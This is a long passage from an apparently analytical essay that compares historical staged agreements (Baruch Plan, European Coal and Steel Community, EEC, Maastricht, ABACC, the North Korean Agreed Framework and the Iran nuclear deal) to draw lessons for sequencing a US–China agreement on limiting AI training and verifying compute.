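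Even after destroying its bombs, a country with the nuclear fuel, the plants and the engineers could have made new ones. Both sides agreed in later talks that the fuel inside the bombs should be kept for other uses, and an American delegate argued that the fuel was the real danger. The United States also had only about seven bombs in early 1946, though one group of its war planners assumed 196. American diplomats could not use the small number to argue at home that disarmament would give up little, because revealing it would itself have been a concession to Moscow.

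On 30 December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the main principles of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan next went to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, so other governments took the abstentions as a refusal. The talks continued without result until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

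### Was the order really the obstacle?

Some evidence suggests that the order of stages was an obstacle to agreement on Baruch's plan. The first detailed attack on the plan in the Soviet press concentrated on the stages, and *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of them. Bernhard Bechhoefer, whose history of the negotiations Wu uses, called the date for eliminating the bombs "perhaps the most fundamental divergence" between the two sides. Zaidi and Dafoe list the order of stages among the structural obstacles to agreement. They think the two countries could have found a balanced bargain more easily if they had been equal in both conventional and nuclear arms.

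But the evidence is stronger that neither government wanted a deal the other could accept. Historians believe Stalin committed himself to building a bomb after August 1945, before Bush had proposed any stages. He did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union, and his negotiators offered only periodic visits to declared plants, with almost nothing on hidden ones. Changing the order of the stages would not have solved that. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable.

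Zaidi and Dafoe find that Baruch's team would accept a deal only if it required no substantial American compromise. By the middle of 1946, the administration had lost any hope it had of a deal and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. They conclude that there were more than enough causes for the failure, and that better policymaking would probably not have prevented it. They also warn that this is a single case and that there is much less historical work on the Soviet side.

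Stalin decided early to build a bomb, so the order of steps was probably not decisive in 1946, though it may still have contributed to the bad faith. A leader who expects his rival to keep its bombs until the last stage has good reason to build his own. Once the rival sees him doing so, it has good reason to keep its bombs.

The Americans also misjudged how long their lead would last. The consultants expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years, and many officials counted on a monopoly for years. The Soviet test came about three and a half years after the consultants reported. A short lead changes the payoffs for Arden and Belmont. Suppose Belmont would learn everything on its own by the fourth year. Racing for ten years would then bring Arden 3 × 60 + 7 × 30 = 390 and Belmont 410, whereas an even split from the start would bring each 500. Arden should disclose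 its methods and settle, but only if it believes its lead is about to disappear.

### What the leading AI country would lose

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. On the reasoning above, a lead that short is worth trading while it lasts. But a government may value six months of AI progress far more than six months of bomb-making. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, while the benefits of AI progress show no sign of levelling off.

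Declaring a large data centre probably reveals little about its location, since a rival can find most of them by satellite. Declaring how many chips it holds and what they are doing would reveal more, and a rival could use those details to plan sabotage. Inspection puts more at risk. Scher and colleagues concede that it could leak sensitive information, and much of that information would belong to private companies. They also expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to chips until engineers can build tamper-resistant devices that show whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one. The leading country would therefore be most exposed at the start, when it trusts its rival least.

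A device that reported only how a chip was used would let Belmont run its checks without learning anything else, so the checks in the example would no longer shift power. Negotiators should be careful about relying on such a device before it exists. In 1946, the consultants hoped to treat nuclear fuel so that it could power a reactor but not a bomb, and the treatment never became an effective safeguard.

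What each side gives up by accepting a compute threshold depends on how high it is. If the threshold is above Arden's largest training run so far, Arden reaches it first and Belmont catches up there. If it is between their largest runs, Arden has to stop while Belmont continues. If it is below both, as the threshold proposed by Scher and colleagues would probably be, Arden keeps its better models and Belmont may not be able to match them, at least until better methods get more out of the permitted compute. Arden still loses the chance to build the next generation first, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead under their agreement.

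### What the follower would lose

If the treaty caps training runs below both countries' largest, Belmont gives up its chance to catch up with Arden. It can leave the treaty and resume training, but it may then be further behind if Arden has more chips ready.

Disclosure could do more lasting damage to Belmont. Like the Soviet Union in 1946, it may gain from its rival's ignorance, here about how many chips it has and how well it can make its own. If some of its chips were smuggled, declaring them would help Arden find and shut down the smugglers. MIRI's staged path calls for confidential reports on data centres in its second stage, two stages before any ceiling applies. Both countries would report, but Belmont could reveal how it got round the chip ban and then see Arden withdraw.

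| Concession | Can the giver reverse it? | What the other side keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring data centres | No, though it can slowly move chips | Knowledge of targets, capacity and possibly suppliers |
| Admitting inspectors | Yes, by expelling them | Anything they learned about methods |
| Freezing training below a ceiling | Yes, within days | Any ground it gained during the freeze |
| Suspending a chip ban | Yes, by restoring it | Chips already delivered |
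| Destroying chips | Only by making or buying more | A temporary advantage in computing power |

Arden and Belmont could reduce the risk by exchanging concessions in pairs. Arden might release a batch of chips on the day Belmont declares a group of data centres, so that neither has to wait for the other. Instead of selling chips, Arden could also rent Belmont computing capacity in Arden's own data centres, which it could cut off at once if Belmont cheated. Belmont would have to accept that Arden could also cut it off for any other reason, and might watch what Belmont was training.

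## When did joint institutions lead to deeper commitments?

The United States and the Soviet Union never settled who would give something up first. France and West Germany avoided that question in 1950 by agreeing to put their coal and steel industries under a joint institution at the same time. In the 1980s, Argentina and Brazil took turns showing each other nuclear plants they had built in secret, and in 1991 they set up a joint inspectorate. Both pairs later accepted far heavier obligations, though scholars disagree about how much the institutions contributed.

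### Coal, steel and the pressure of 1950

By 1950 West Germany was recovering quickly, and France was losing the means to hold it back. The Western Allies still capped German steel output, and an international authority decided how much of the Ruhr's coal and steel had to be exported. But the United States wanted a strong West Germany as an ally against the Soviet Union and was unlikely to keep these controls for long. Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, had pressed the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, for a new policy on Germany, and the two were due to meet in London on 11 May.

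On 9 May 1950, Schuman proposed that France and West Germany place all their coal and steel production under a common High Authority, which other countries could join. His statement, which the European Union publishes as the *Schuman Declaration May 1950*, calls this "one limited but decisive point" and the first step towards a European federation. West Germany would exchange the victors' controls for rules that also bound France. France would give up controls it was about to lose anyway in return for some that might last.

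The Korean War began six weeks later. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, told the American high commissioner that Stalin had the same plan for Europe, according to the Alcide Project, a website about the proposed European army. The United States then asked its allies to prepare for German rearmament, according to the French museum Mémorial Alsace-Moselle. This extra pressure could have wrecked Schuman's plan. Jean Monnet, who had drafted it, feared that West Germany would lose interest in sharing its steel once the Allies offered it an army. American officials helped save the plan by pressing the Germans to break up the Ruhr's big coal and steel combines, as France demanded.

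Six countries (France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) signed the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951). Its High Authority had nine members, who served for six years and could not take instructions from any government. They voted by majority, and their decisions were binding. The Authority had its own income from a levy on coal and steel, which it could set at up to 1 per cent without the governments' approval. Its inspectors had the same powers as a country's own tax officials, and a company that knowingly gave them false information could be fined up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover.

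National governments sat on a separate Council and kept control of the most drastic measures. The High Authority needed the Council's agreement to impose production quotas in a slump, and a two-thirds Council majority to penalise a state that broke the treaty. The treaty had a fifty-year term and no withdrawal clause.

Some obligations grew automatically in steps. Italy, whose steel industry was weak, could keep its duties on steel from the other members during a five-year transition. But the ceiling on those duties fell by 10 per cent in the second year and by 70 per cent in the fifth, according to the treaty text published by the FCDO, Britain's foreign ministry.

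### The army that France refused

René Pleven, the French prime minister, responded to the American request in October 1950 by proposing a European army with German units in it. The same six countries signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952, but the French parliament did not vote on it for more than two years.

Emmanuel Mourlon-Druol, a historian of European integration, gives several reasons why France rejected the European Defence Community treaty. By 1954 Stalin was dead and the Korean War was over, so a Soviet attack seemed less likely than in 1950. The elections of June 1951 had strengthened the Gaullists and the Communists, who both opposed a European army. West German negotiators had also removed the terms that gave their country a lower status than France, so the treaty was no longer quite what Pleven had proposed.

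Pierre Mendès France, who became prime minister in June 1954, tried to persuade the other five countries to give national governments more control over the army. The CVCE (1997), a research centre on European integration, recounts that he failed and refused to risk his government on the treaty. On 30 August the National Assembly voted 319 to 264 to postpone the debate, which killed the treaty. Time's *The Assassination* reported that Mendès France and his cabinet abstained. Four of the other five countries had already ratified the treaty, and Italy was ready to.

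The same National Assembly had approved the coal and steel treaty in December 1951, during the Korean War, so the 1951 elections alone can't explain why one treaty passed and the other failed. The fading alarm could explain the difference, but so could the subject, because a deputy willing to share steel mills might never have agreed to share an army.

The Coal and Steel Community had been working for two years by the time of the vote, but this did nothing to save the defence treaty. Neither did American threats to reconsider the defence of Europe. France also failed to stop German rearmament. West Germany joined NATO in 1955 and, as Mourlon-Druol points out, gained much more than the treaty would have given it.

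### Did the institutions create their own support?

The political scientist Ernst Haas studied the early years of the Coal and Steel Community and concluded in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) that joint institutions can build support for further steps. Companies, unions and parties learn to use the new institution and direct their demands to it. Integrating one industry also creates problems that governments can solve only by integrating others. For example, a common market in coal works badly if railways charge more to carry foreign coal than domestic coal. Haas called this process spillover.

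In *The Choice for Europe* (1998), Andrew Moravcsik examined five major European bargains from the 1950s to the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. He concluded that governments agreed to integrate further when their economic interests, mainly those of large producers, converged. They then gave powers to joint institutions to make it harder for one another to back out. In his account, these institutions helped keep governments to their commitments but did not make them want deeper ones.

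Haas's best evidence is that some opponents of the first step supported the next one. The German Social Democrats voted against the coal and steel treaty in 1952 but for the European Economic Community (EEC), a much broader common market, in 1957. Unions had reason to like the High Authority, whose aid to workers helped make pit closures bearable. By early 1962 it had allotted about $50 million, matched by governments, to support and retrain some 115,000 workers, according to *EEC Farm Policy* (1962), an issue of the Community's own bulletin. But the Social Democrats also had other reasons to change their minds. One of their main objections in 1952 had been French control of the Saar, a German coal region that France had returned by 1957.

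The coal crisis is evidence against Haas's theory. When unsold coal piled up in 1959, the High Authority asked the Council for emergency powers to limit production, and the Council refused. If joint institutions gained authority whenever a problem crossed borders, the High Authority should have gained it then.

Moravcsik can point to Charles de Gaulle, who had fought the defence treaty and disliked supranational institutions. When he returned to power in 1958, the year the EEC started work, he could have refused to carry out its treaty. Instead he devalued the franc and cut public spending, and France made its first tariff cut on schedule in January 1959. An open European market suited French farmers and the industries he wanted to modernise. But the fixed date for the tariff cut may also have mattered, because de Gaulle had only months to decide whether to comply with the treaty or openly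 break it.

### A veto that ran out

The EEC's members planned to complete their common market in three four-year stages. They cut tariffs in automatic steps. The *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* set dates for the early cuts, with the aim of reducing each duty by at least 25 per cent by the end of the first stage and 50 per cent by the end of the second.

The members could move from the first stage to the second only after a Council of national ministers found that they had essentially achieved the first stage's aims and met their obligations.

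| When the Council votes | Majority needed | What happens if the vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| End of year 4 (1961) | All members | The first stage continues for a year |
| End of year 5 (1962) | All members | The first stage continues for another year |
| End of year 6 (1963) | A weighted majority, with no veto for any one country | Any member can take the matter to a three-person arbitration board, whose decision binds everyone |

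One government could therefore delay the second stage by two years at most. The ministers could extend the later stages only if they all agreed, and the whole transition could not last more than fifteen years. When it ended, all the common market's rules would apply, and no government could prevent that without breaking the treaty.

France still used its temporary veto in December 1961, when it refused to enter the second stage without a common farm policy. French farmers grew more grain than they could sell at home and wanted to export it to West Germany, where the government protected high-cost farms. The Spectator (1962), a British magazine, reported that ministers met almost without a break from Monday morning to the early hours of Saturday in the week before Christmas and still could not agree.

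The treaty allowed the ministers to wait another year, but none of them wanted to. The press report *E.E.C. Talks On Farm Policy In doldrums* noted that on 30 December they extended the first stage by only two weeks. They reached a deal in the early hours of 14 January and acted as if the deadline had not passed. The Council of the European Economic Community's *Décision du Conseil concernant le passage à la deuxième étape* (1962) found that the first stage's main aims had been achieved and backdated the second stage to 1 January.

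During those two weeks, the ministers had agreed on what France would get in return for its vote, but they had learned nothing new about the previous four years. France had some grounds for asking, since the treaty promised a common farm policy. Still, the finding shows how a conditional step can become a negotiated one if every party has a vote on whether the condition has been met.

Under the deal, a joint fund would help pay for farm exports. *EEC Farm Policy* reports that West Germany would pay up to 31 per cent of the fund and France at least 17.5 per cent, although France would be one of the two countries to gain most. West Germany won a year's delay before grain prices began to converge. The European Commission, the EEC's counterpart to the High Authority, also gained power. A government could block farm imports in an emergency, but the Commission then had four working days to decide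 whether the block could stay.

Haas and Moravcsik could both cite this result as support. For Haas, The Spectator's *Over the Weir* (1962) found that the final terms differed little from what the Commission had proposed weeks earlier. It suggested that ministers had dragged out the talks mainly to show their farm lobbies that they had tried. But a skilled official proposes what governments are likely to accept, so the similarity does not show that the Commission changed anyone's mind. The division of the money fits Moravcsik's account better.

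The next stage was due on 1 January 1966 and would allow the other countries to outvote France on farm policy. In July 1965 President de Gaulle withdrew his ministers from the Council, partly to prevent this and partly because the Commission wanted the Community to have its own revenue. They came back seven months later, after the six members had recorded France's view that no country should be outvoted when its very important national interests were at stake. The third stage had begun on time despite the boycott, and the members removed the last tariffs between them in July 1968, eighteen months early. Majority voting formally remained, but governments rarely outvoted one another for years after the crisis.

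Moravcsik thinks de Gaulle cared mainly about selling French wheat. Robert Lieshout, Mathieu Segers and Anna van der Vleuten checked his references in 2004 and argued that many did not support this reading. Haas changed his view after the boycott, and by the mid-1970s he was calling theories of regional integration obsolescent.

### A currency with a default date

The members first planned a monetary union in 1970, to be completed in stages by 1980, but the plan failed during the currency turmoil of the early 1970s. In 1989 a committee of central bankers under Jacques Delors, the president of the Commission, proposed three new stages. According to Loth's *Negotiating the Maastricht Treaty*, the committee recommended a clear commitment to the last stage from the start, but did not say when or on what conditions the members would move from one stage to the next.

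France had been pressing for monetary union since 1984, mainly to end the dominance of West Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank. West Germany resisted, partly from fear of inflation, but the fall of the Berlin Wall in November 1989 gave France leverage. President François Mitterrand made his support for German reunification depend on talks about a common currency, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl soon agreed to a date for opening them. In February 1990, one of Mitterrand's advisers argued that France should also negotiate closer political union while Germany was still divided and needed the Community, because a united Germany might not need anyone.

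Germany united in October 1990, while most of the obligations were still years away. Later that month, the heads of government set 1 January 1994 as the start of the second stage, according to the CVCE. The Maastricht Treaty set a default date for the third stage, when exchange rates would be permanently fixed. Under the *Article from the Treaty on European Union relating to the convergence criteria* (1992), governments had until the end of 1996 to decide whether most members met the tests on inflation, public finances, exchange rates and interest rates. If they had not set a start date by the end of 1997, the third stage would begin on 1 January 1999 with whichever countries qualified.

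That default was necessary. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 13 December 1996* (1996), the heads of government found that most members did not meet the conditions, and twelve of the fifteen had excessive deficits. If the third stage had depended on the majority test alone, it would have stalled. Instead, governments had a little over a year to qualify or be left out. Eleven countries began the monetary union on the default date, more than eight years after German unification had removed France's strongest means of pressure.

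The deadline also put pressure on the standards. Italy imposed a special tax to reduce its deficit, and France counted a large one-off payment from France Télécom as revenue. The governments admitted Belgium and Italy with public debts of around 120 per cent of national income, twice the treaty's reference level, on the grounds that the debts were falling. The fixed date produced a monetary union, but its members had converged less than the tests were meant to ensure.

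Moravcsik's theory explains well why France and Germany wanted the deal, since French pressure began long before the Wall fell and German exporters disliked swings in exchange rates. It explains less well why Germany carried out the deal after unification, when some of its leading politicians were talking about delaying it. Haas would stress the habits and expectations that had grown up around the institutions. A simpler explanation is that the third stage was automatic, so postponing it would have required a new agreement by all members. For Kohl, postponement would also have meant abandoning a project to which he had tied his reputation.

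### How Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear programmes

Neither Argentina nor Brazil had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both considered unfair because it let five countries keep their bombs. Both wanted to enrich uranium, which means increasing the share of it that can sustain a chain reaction. The same technology can produce fuel for a power station or material for a weapon, so each had reason to worry about the other's work.

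| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 1980 | The two military governments agree to cooperate on peaceful nuclear energy |
| November 1985 | Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, both civilians, issue a joint declaration on nuclear policy and set up a working group |
| July 1987 | Sarney visits Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu |
| April 1988 | Alfonsín visits Brazil's enrichment plant at Iperó |
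| November 1990 | New presidents agree on a common system of nuclear accounting |
| July 1991 | A treaty bans nuclear explosives in both countries and creates a joint inspectorate, ABACC |
| December 1991 | Both countries and ABACC sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| 1994 | Both bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, fully into force for themselves |
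| 1995 and 1998 | Argentina, then Brazil, joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

In October 1979, seven months before their first nuclear agreement, Argentina and Brazil reached a settlement with Paraguay over a huge dam that Brazil was building at Itaipu, upstream of Argentina on the Paraná river. The two countries had argued about the dam for years. During the Falklands War of 1982, Brazil represented Argentina's interests in London.

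Argentina and Brazil still kept parts of their nuclear programmes secret after the agreement. Argentina revealed only in November 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil did the same in 1987. But each government told the other shortly before it told the world, so that the news would cause less alarm.

The presidents' visits showed each side's scientists and officials what the other had built, although they did not verify amounts of uranium as an inspection would. Each visit revealed something the host could not make secret again, but the other country hosted a visit in return within nine months. In 1990 Brazil's new president, Fernando Collor, went further and publicly closed a deep shaft in the Amazon that the military had apparently dug for nuclear tests.

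The two governments created ABACC eleven years after their first agreement, when they were already cooperating. They needed it to turn trust between particular presidents into a routine that did not depend on who was in office.

### Inspectors from the other country

ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, has a small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro. Each country appoints two of the four members of the agency's governing commission. The post of chief executive alternates every year between an Argentine and a Brazilian.

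A nuclear plant keeps accounts of the material it holds and reports them to its national authority, which passes the figures to ABACC. ABACC sends inspectors to compare the accounts with the material. They count and weigh containers, take measurements and samples, and check seals and cameras. Argentine inspectors go to Brazilian plants, and vice versa. Most work for nuclear organisations at home and answer to ABACC only during missions.

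The arrangement gives the job of inspecting to people with both the knowledge and the motive to look carefully. But two friendly governments might agree to overlook each other's breaches. The agreement with the IAEA guards against this by requiring the IAEA to reach its own conclusions, even though the two agencies often inspect together and share equipment. If either country seriously breaks the 1991 treaty, the other may suspend or end it.

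Inspection has not removed all secrecy. Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to protect their design, which led to a dispute with the IAEA in 2004. They settled it by agreeing that Brazil would keep the centrifuges covered but give inspectors a better view of the equipment around them. Similar compromises might help with AI data centres, although uranium inspectors have the advantage that they can check how much material enters and leaves a room without seeing the machines inside.

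Argentina and Brazil's commitments deepened quickly between 1991 and 1998 but have grown little since. Both countries have declined to sign the Additional Protocol, an IAEA agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control exports of nuclear equipment, accepted the two countries' arrangement with ABACC, their joint inspection agency, as an alternative to the Protocol for some sensitive exports. ABACC helped both countries accept international inspection in the 1990s, but later gave them a reason to refuse wider inspection.

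### Civilian rule, debt and outside pressure

One explanation for the change is the return of civilian rule. Alfonsín and Sarney wanted control over nuclear programmes that their armed forces had shaped, and an agreement between the two countries made it harder for the generals to justify secrecy. The visits to enrichment plants began only after both countries had civilian presidents. But military governments had already settled the dam dispute and signed the 1980 agreement, so civilian rule deepened an existing process.

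Economic crisis is another explanation. Argentina and Brazil both struggled with foreign debt after 1982, and their nuclear programmes were short of money. Etel Solingen, in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994), argues that leaders who want to open their economies have reason to give up nuclear ambitions, because they need foreign lenders, investors and technology. Consistent with her argument, the two countries signed the treaty that founded Mercosur, their common market with Paraguay and Uruguay, four months before the one that created ABACC. But her argument explains the early 1990s better than 1985, when neither government was liberalising much.

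The effect of outside pressure is the hardest to judge. A 1978 American law stopped nuclear exports to countries that did not accept inspection of all their nuclear plants, and in 1990 Germany, a major supplier to both Argentina and Brazil, announced that it would apply the same rule. These restrictions made it harder for the two rivals to stay outside the inspection system. Shared resentment of the restrictions also brought them together, and their 1980 agreement was partly a joint answer to the supplier countries. ABACC, their joint inspection agency, let them accept full inspection on terms they had written themselves. The pressure might have produced much less if their only choice had been the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they had condemned for twenty years.

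All these influences were present by 1991, so their effects can't be separated using one case. The sequence makes it unlikely that ABACC caused the change, because it was itself a late result. ABACC more plausibly affected what followed. When Argentina and Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors were already checking all their declared material, so joining required little more of them.

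### Conditions that AI rivals lack

In both regions, the governments had decided to stop treating each other as enemies before they set up the joint institution. Each institution had its own tasks from the start, and the High Authority also had its own income. The US-China incident channel, by contrast, has no known staff and no agreed definition of an incident. Wider economic projects also helped by giving companies a reason to want good relations to continue. The United States and China trade heavily, but Washington is cutting ties in advanced chips.

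France could take the risk of a stronger Germany because the United States had troops there and would protect France if the experiment went wrong. American officials also pushed both sides to compromise. No third power could protect the United States and China from each other or press them both to settle. Fear of AI might unite Washington and Beijing as fear of the Soviet Union united the six, but the Soviet threat came from outside, whereas the AI systems that worry each government include those of its own companies.

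Argentina and Brazil had no such protector, but they were not in a weapons race. Neither had a bomb, and a lack of money slowed both programmes. They could spend years on visits and working groups because a year's delay was unlikely to leave either country vulnerable to the other. American and Chinese companies are now competing to build stronger AI, and a government that expects a decisive advantage from winning would see the same delay as much riskier.

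The closest parallel is between the chip restrictions on China and the Allied controls on the Ruhr. In both cases, the stronger side could offer to replace one-sided controls with shared ones. Belmont might accept inspectors in its data centres if Arden lifted the chip ban and accepted them too, much as West Germany accepted the High Authority. But West Germany was a defeated country under partial occupation, with no other way to end the controls, whereas Belmont can try to make its own chips.

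Conditions in Europe when the Coal and Steel Community was founded were more like those among America's allies today than those between the United States and China. The bridge powers in Abecassis and colleagues' plan are mostly friendly democracies, and many already rely on American protection. A joint AI institution among them might well grow as the Community did, but that alone would not bring the United States or China closer to accepting a limit on AI capabilities.

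## What happened when the pressure lifted before the later steps were due?

Israel and the Palestinians signed a staged agreement in 1993, as did the United States and North Korea in 1994 and the United States and Iran in 2015. All three pairs signed under heavy pressure and were still enemies at the time, unlike France and West Germany or Argentina and Brazil. They carried out most of the early steps but never completed the late ones.

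### The North Korean freeze of 1994

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. IAEA inspectors soon found discrepancies in its plutonium figures. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it for use in bombs. When the IAEA demanded access to two more sites in February 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal once the United States agreed to talk. In the spring of 1994, its technicians began unloading fuel from the Yongbyon reactor with no inspectors present.

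The Clinton administration reportedly planned an air strike on Yongbyon, although senior officials assumed it would start a full-scale war (Pollack, *The United States, North Korea, and the End*, 2003). Former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang in June 1994, which gave both governments a way out of the confrontation. Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, offered to freeze the nuclear programme in return for talks, and in October the two countries signed the Agreed Framework. The table is based on the text in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994).

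| Step | When it was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its reactors and reprocessing plant, with the IAEA watching | Within one month | Done on time, and held until December 2002 |
| The United States arranges deliveries of heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year | From the third month | Often late, and stopped in December 2002 |
| The United States arranges two new reactors | Target date of 2003 | Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002 |
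| North Korea satisfies the IAEA about all its nuclear material, including past production | When "a significant portion" of the reactor project is complete, before key nuclear parts arrive | Never fell due |
| North Korea dismantles its old reactors | By the time the new ones are complete | Never fell due |
| The two countries exchange ambassadors | "As progress is made" on each side's concerns | Never happened |

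The new reactors were light-water reactors, whose spent fuel is harder to turn into weapons. North Korea also could not make their fuel, so it would have depended on foreign suppliers.

Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, explained the order of the steps at an April 2002 briefing, published as the Arms Control Association's *Progress and Challenges in Denuclearizing North Korea*. His North Korean counterpart, Kang Sok Ju, told him he did not trust the United States, and Gallucci replied that he did not trust North Korea either. They therefore wrote a list of reciprocal steps that legally bound neither side. North Korea stopped making plutonium at once but kept secret how much it already had, because its promise to reveal the amount later gave the United States a reason to build the first part of the reactors. The United States would withhold the nuclear parts until the inspectors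 were satisfied.

### A joint organisation that depended on its members' budgets

The United States, South Korea and Japan founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in March 1995 to build the reactors and supply the oil. South Korea offered to pay 70 per cent of the estimated $4.6 billion for the reactors, and Japan about $1 billion, but nobody had made a similar commitment for the oil.

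Less than three weeks after the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, the Republicans, who mostly disliked the deal, won both houses of Congress. The Framework was not a treaty, so it did not need Senate approval, but the administration still depended heavily on Congress to carry it out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* pointed out. Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress to expect a cost of $20 to $30 million a year, which proved far too low. *KEDO* (Aoki, 2017) describes how the organisation recruited the European Union partly to help pay for the oil, borrowed from a Japanese-funded account, and still delivered the oil late.

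KEDO was otherwise an effective joint institution, which its first South Korean deputy director called "a camouflaged inter-Korean dialogue". It negotiated a supply contract and eight protocols with a government that none of its founders recognised, and its staff used their identity cards as passports. It removed part of a mountain and built a port, roads and housing for the workforce. When North Korea withdrew its workers in 2001 to demand higher pay, KEDO replaced them with workers from Uzbekistan.

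But KEDO had no income of its own, unlike the High Authority that ran Europe's coal and steel, and member governments on its board could stop its work. North Korea complained about the slow reactor construction and asked for compensation, but each delay also gave it more time before it had to explain its past production. American opponents of the deal could then cite the missing explanation as a reason not to spend more.

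### Two months in the winter of 2002

George W. Bush became president in January 2001 with advisers who disagreed about the Framework. Some thought North Korea would give up its weapons if offered enough in return, while others wanted to withdraw and seek regime change, according to the Arms Control Association. On 6 March Secretary of State Colin Powell said the administration would continue where Clinton had left off, but Bush contradicted him the next day.

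By 2002 the administration wanted the inspections to start early, because the IAEA needed three to four years to complete them and the nuclear parts for the reactors might be ready in about that time. Some analysts argued that North Korea's refusal to begin was already an "anticipatory breach". Gallucci found no support for this in the text or the negotiating record, since North Korea had always said inspections would follow the first part of construction. Marc Vogelaar of KEDO nevertheless told the same briefing that inspections had to begin at once. The text set the order of the steps but allowed no time for the inspections between them, so a long pause was likely even if everyone complied.

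That summer, American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea had a secret programme to enrich uranium, which could give it a second route to a bomb. An American envoy, James Kelly, confronted North Korean officials in October and later said they had admitted it. KEDO's board voted in November to stop the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December, announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and restarted Yongbyon.

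The reactor project took longer to end. Kerr writes in *U.S., Allies End North Korea Reactor Project* that Washington repeatedly pressed the board to cancel it and that South Korea resisted, so the board first suspended the work in December 2003. The last workers left in January 2006, and the board cancelled the project on 31 May. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb that October.

### Who was to blame?

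The argument that North Korea acted in bad faith rests on its enrichment programme. The Framework committed North Korea to carrying out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment, and the programme probably began in the late 1990s, before Bush took office. By then, however, the United States had also fallen behind on its promises. The timing fits a government that always meant to cheat and one that was protecting itself against an American default equally well. North Korea's prompt compliance with the freeze doesn't show which explanation is right, because a government with a secret second route to the bomb could close the first without giving up its pursuit of the bomb.

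The change of president explains much of how the United States responded. When Clinton's officials suspected in 1998 that an underground site at Kumchang-ri was nuclear, they used continuing talks to get American inspectors in twice, and the first visit found no nuclear activity. Bush's envoy instead required North Korea to dismantle its enrichment programme before high-level talks could resume. A former KEDO adviser writes in 38 North's *KEDO* (2021) that the organisation did not fail and that the Bush administration "pushed it off a cliff". He had worked for the project, though, and KEDO's board formally blamed North Korea's failure to perform. The Kumchang-ri visits show that another response was available, but any president would have struggled to send nuclear parts to a country caught enriching uranium.

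The design would have caused trouble whoever was in power, because it tied inspection and dismantling to progress on the reactors. Aoki lists three remaining obstacles to completing them. Suppliers wanted protection from accident claims. The United States and North Korea needed a separate nuclear cooperation agreement. The North Korean grid could not carry the power from even one reactor, and no KEDO member wanted to pay for an upgrade, which would cost a billion dollars or more. These obstacles all existed before Bush took office and had nothing to do with enrichment, so the later steps would probably have been years late even if both governments had wanted them.

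Pollack concludes that by 2002 neither government saw a compelling reason to keep the agreement, and that the intelligence findings allowed both to declare their obligations void. The freeze itself had helped weaken the American motive, because once the reactors stopped, Americans had less to fear from North Korea and so less reason to pay for oil.

### What eight years of freeze were worth

In 1993 the CIA thought North Korea already had enough plutonium for one or two bombs. In 1994 the country was building two larger reactors. Gallucci estimated that within five to seven years its programme would have been producing about 150 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about thirty bombs. Pollack gives a higher figure, about 275 kilograms a year, for the two new reactors alone. North Korea never finished either reactor, even after the freeze ended.

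KEDO had spent about $1.1 billion by April 2002, including $350 million on oil. That was cheap if the alternative was North Korea having dozens of nuclear weapons a decade earlier. But the freeze left North Korea able to resume its nuclear program. About 8,000 spent fuel rods stayed in a cooling pond at Yongbyon because the Framework delayed their removal until the new reactors' nuclear parts began to arrive. The rods held enough plutonium for several bombs, and in 2003 no inspectors were there to stop North Korea from extracting it.

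### A calendar for Iran

Iran's nuclear agreement followed a decade of growing pressure. The UN Security Council had imposed sanctions since 2006, and American and European measures in 2012 roughly halved Iran's oil exports. Iran had leverage too, because it had installed so many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, that American officials thought it could produce enough material for a bomb in two to three months. Israel threatened to attack Iran to prevent this.

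In July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The plan gave each stage a named day.

| Day | What triggered it | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day, 18 October 2015 | Ninety days after the Security Council's endorsement | Iran starts reducing its programme, and the others prepare to lift sanctions |
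| Implementation Day, 16 January 2016 | An IAEA report that Iran has done the listed work | Most nuclear sanctions end or lapse |
| Transition Day, October 2023 | Eight years after Adoption Day, or earlier if the IAEA concludes that all nuclear material in Iran is in peaceful use | UN missile restrictions end, the EU lifts its remaining nuclear sanctions, Iran seeks to ratify wider inspections, and the US administration seeks to repeal certain sanctions by law |
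| Termination Day, October 2025 | Ten years after Adoption Day | The Security Council closes the case |

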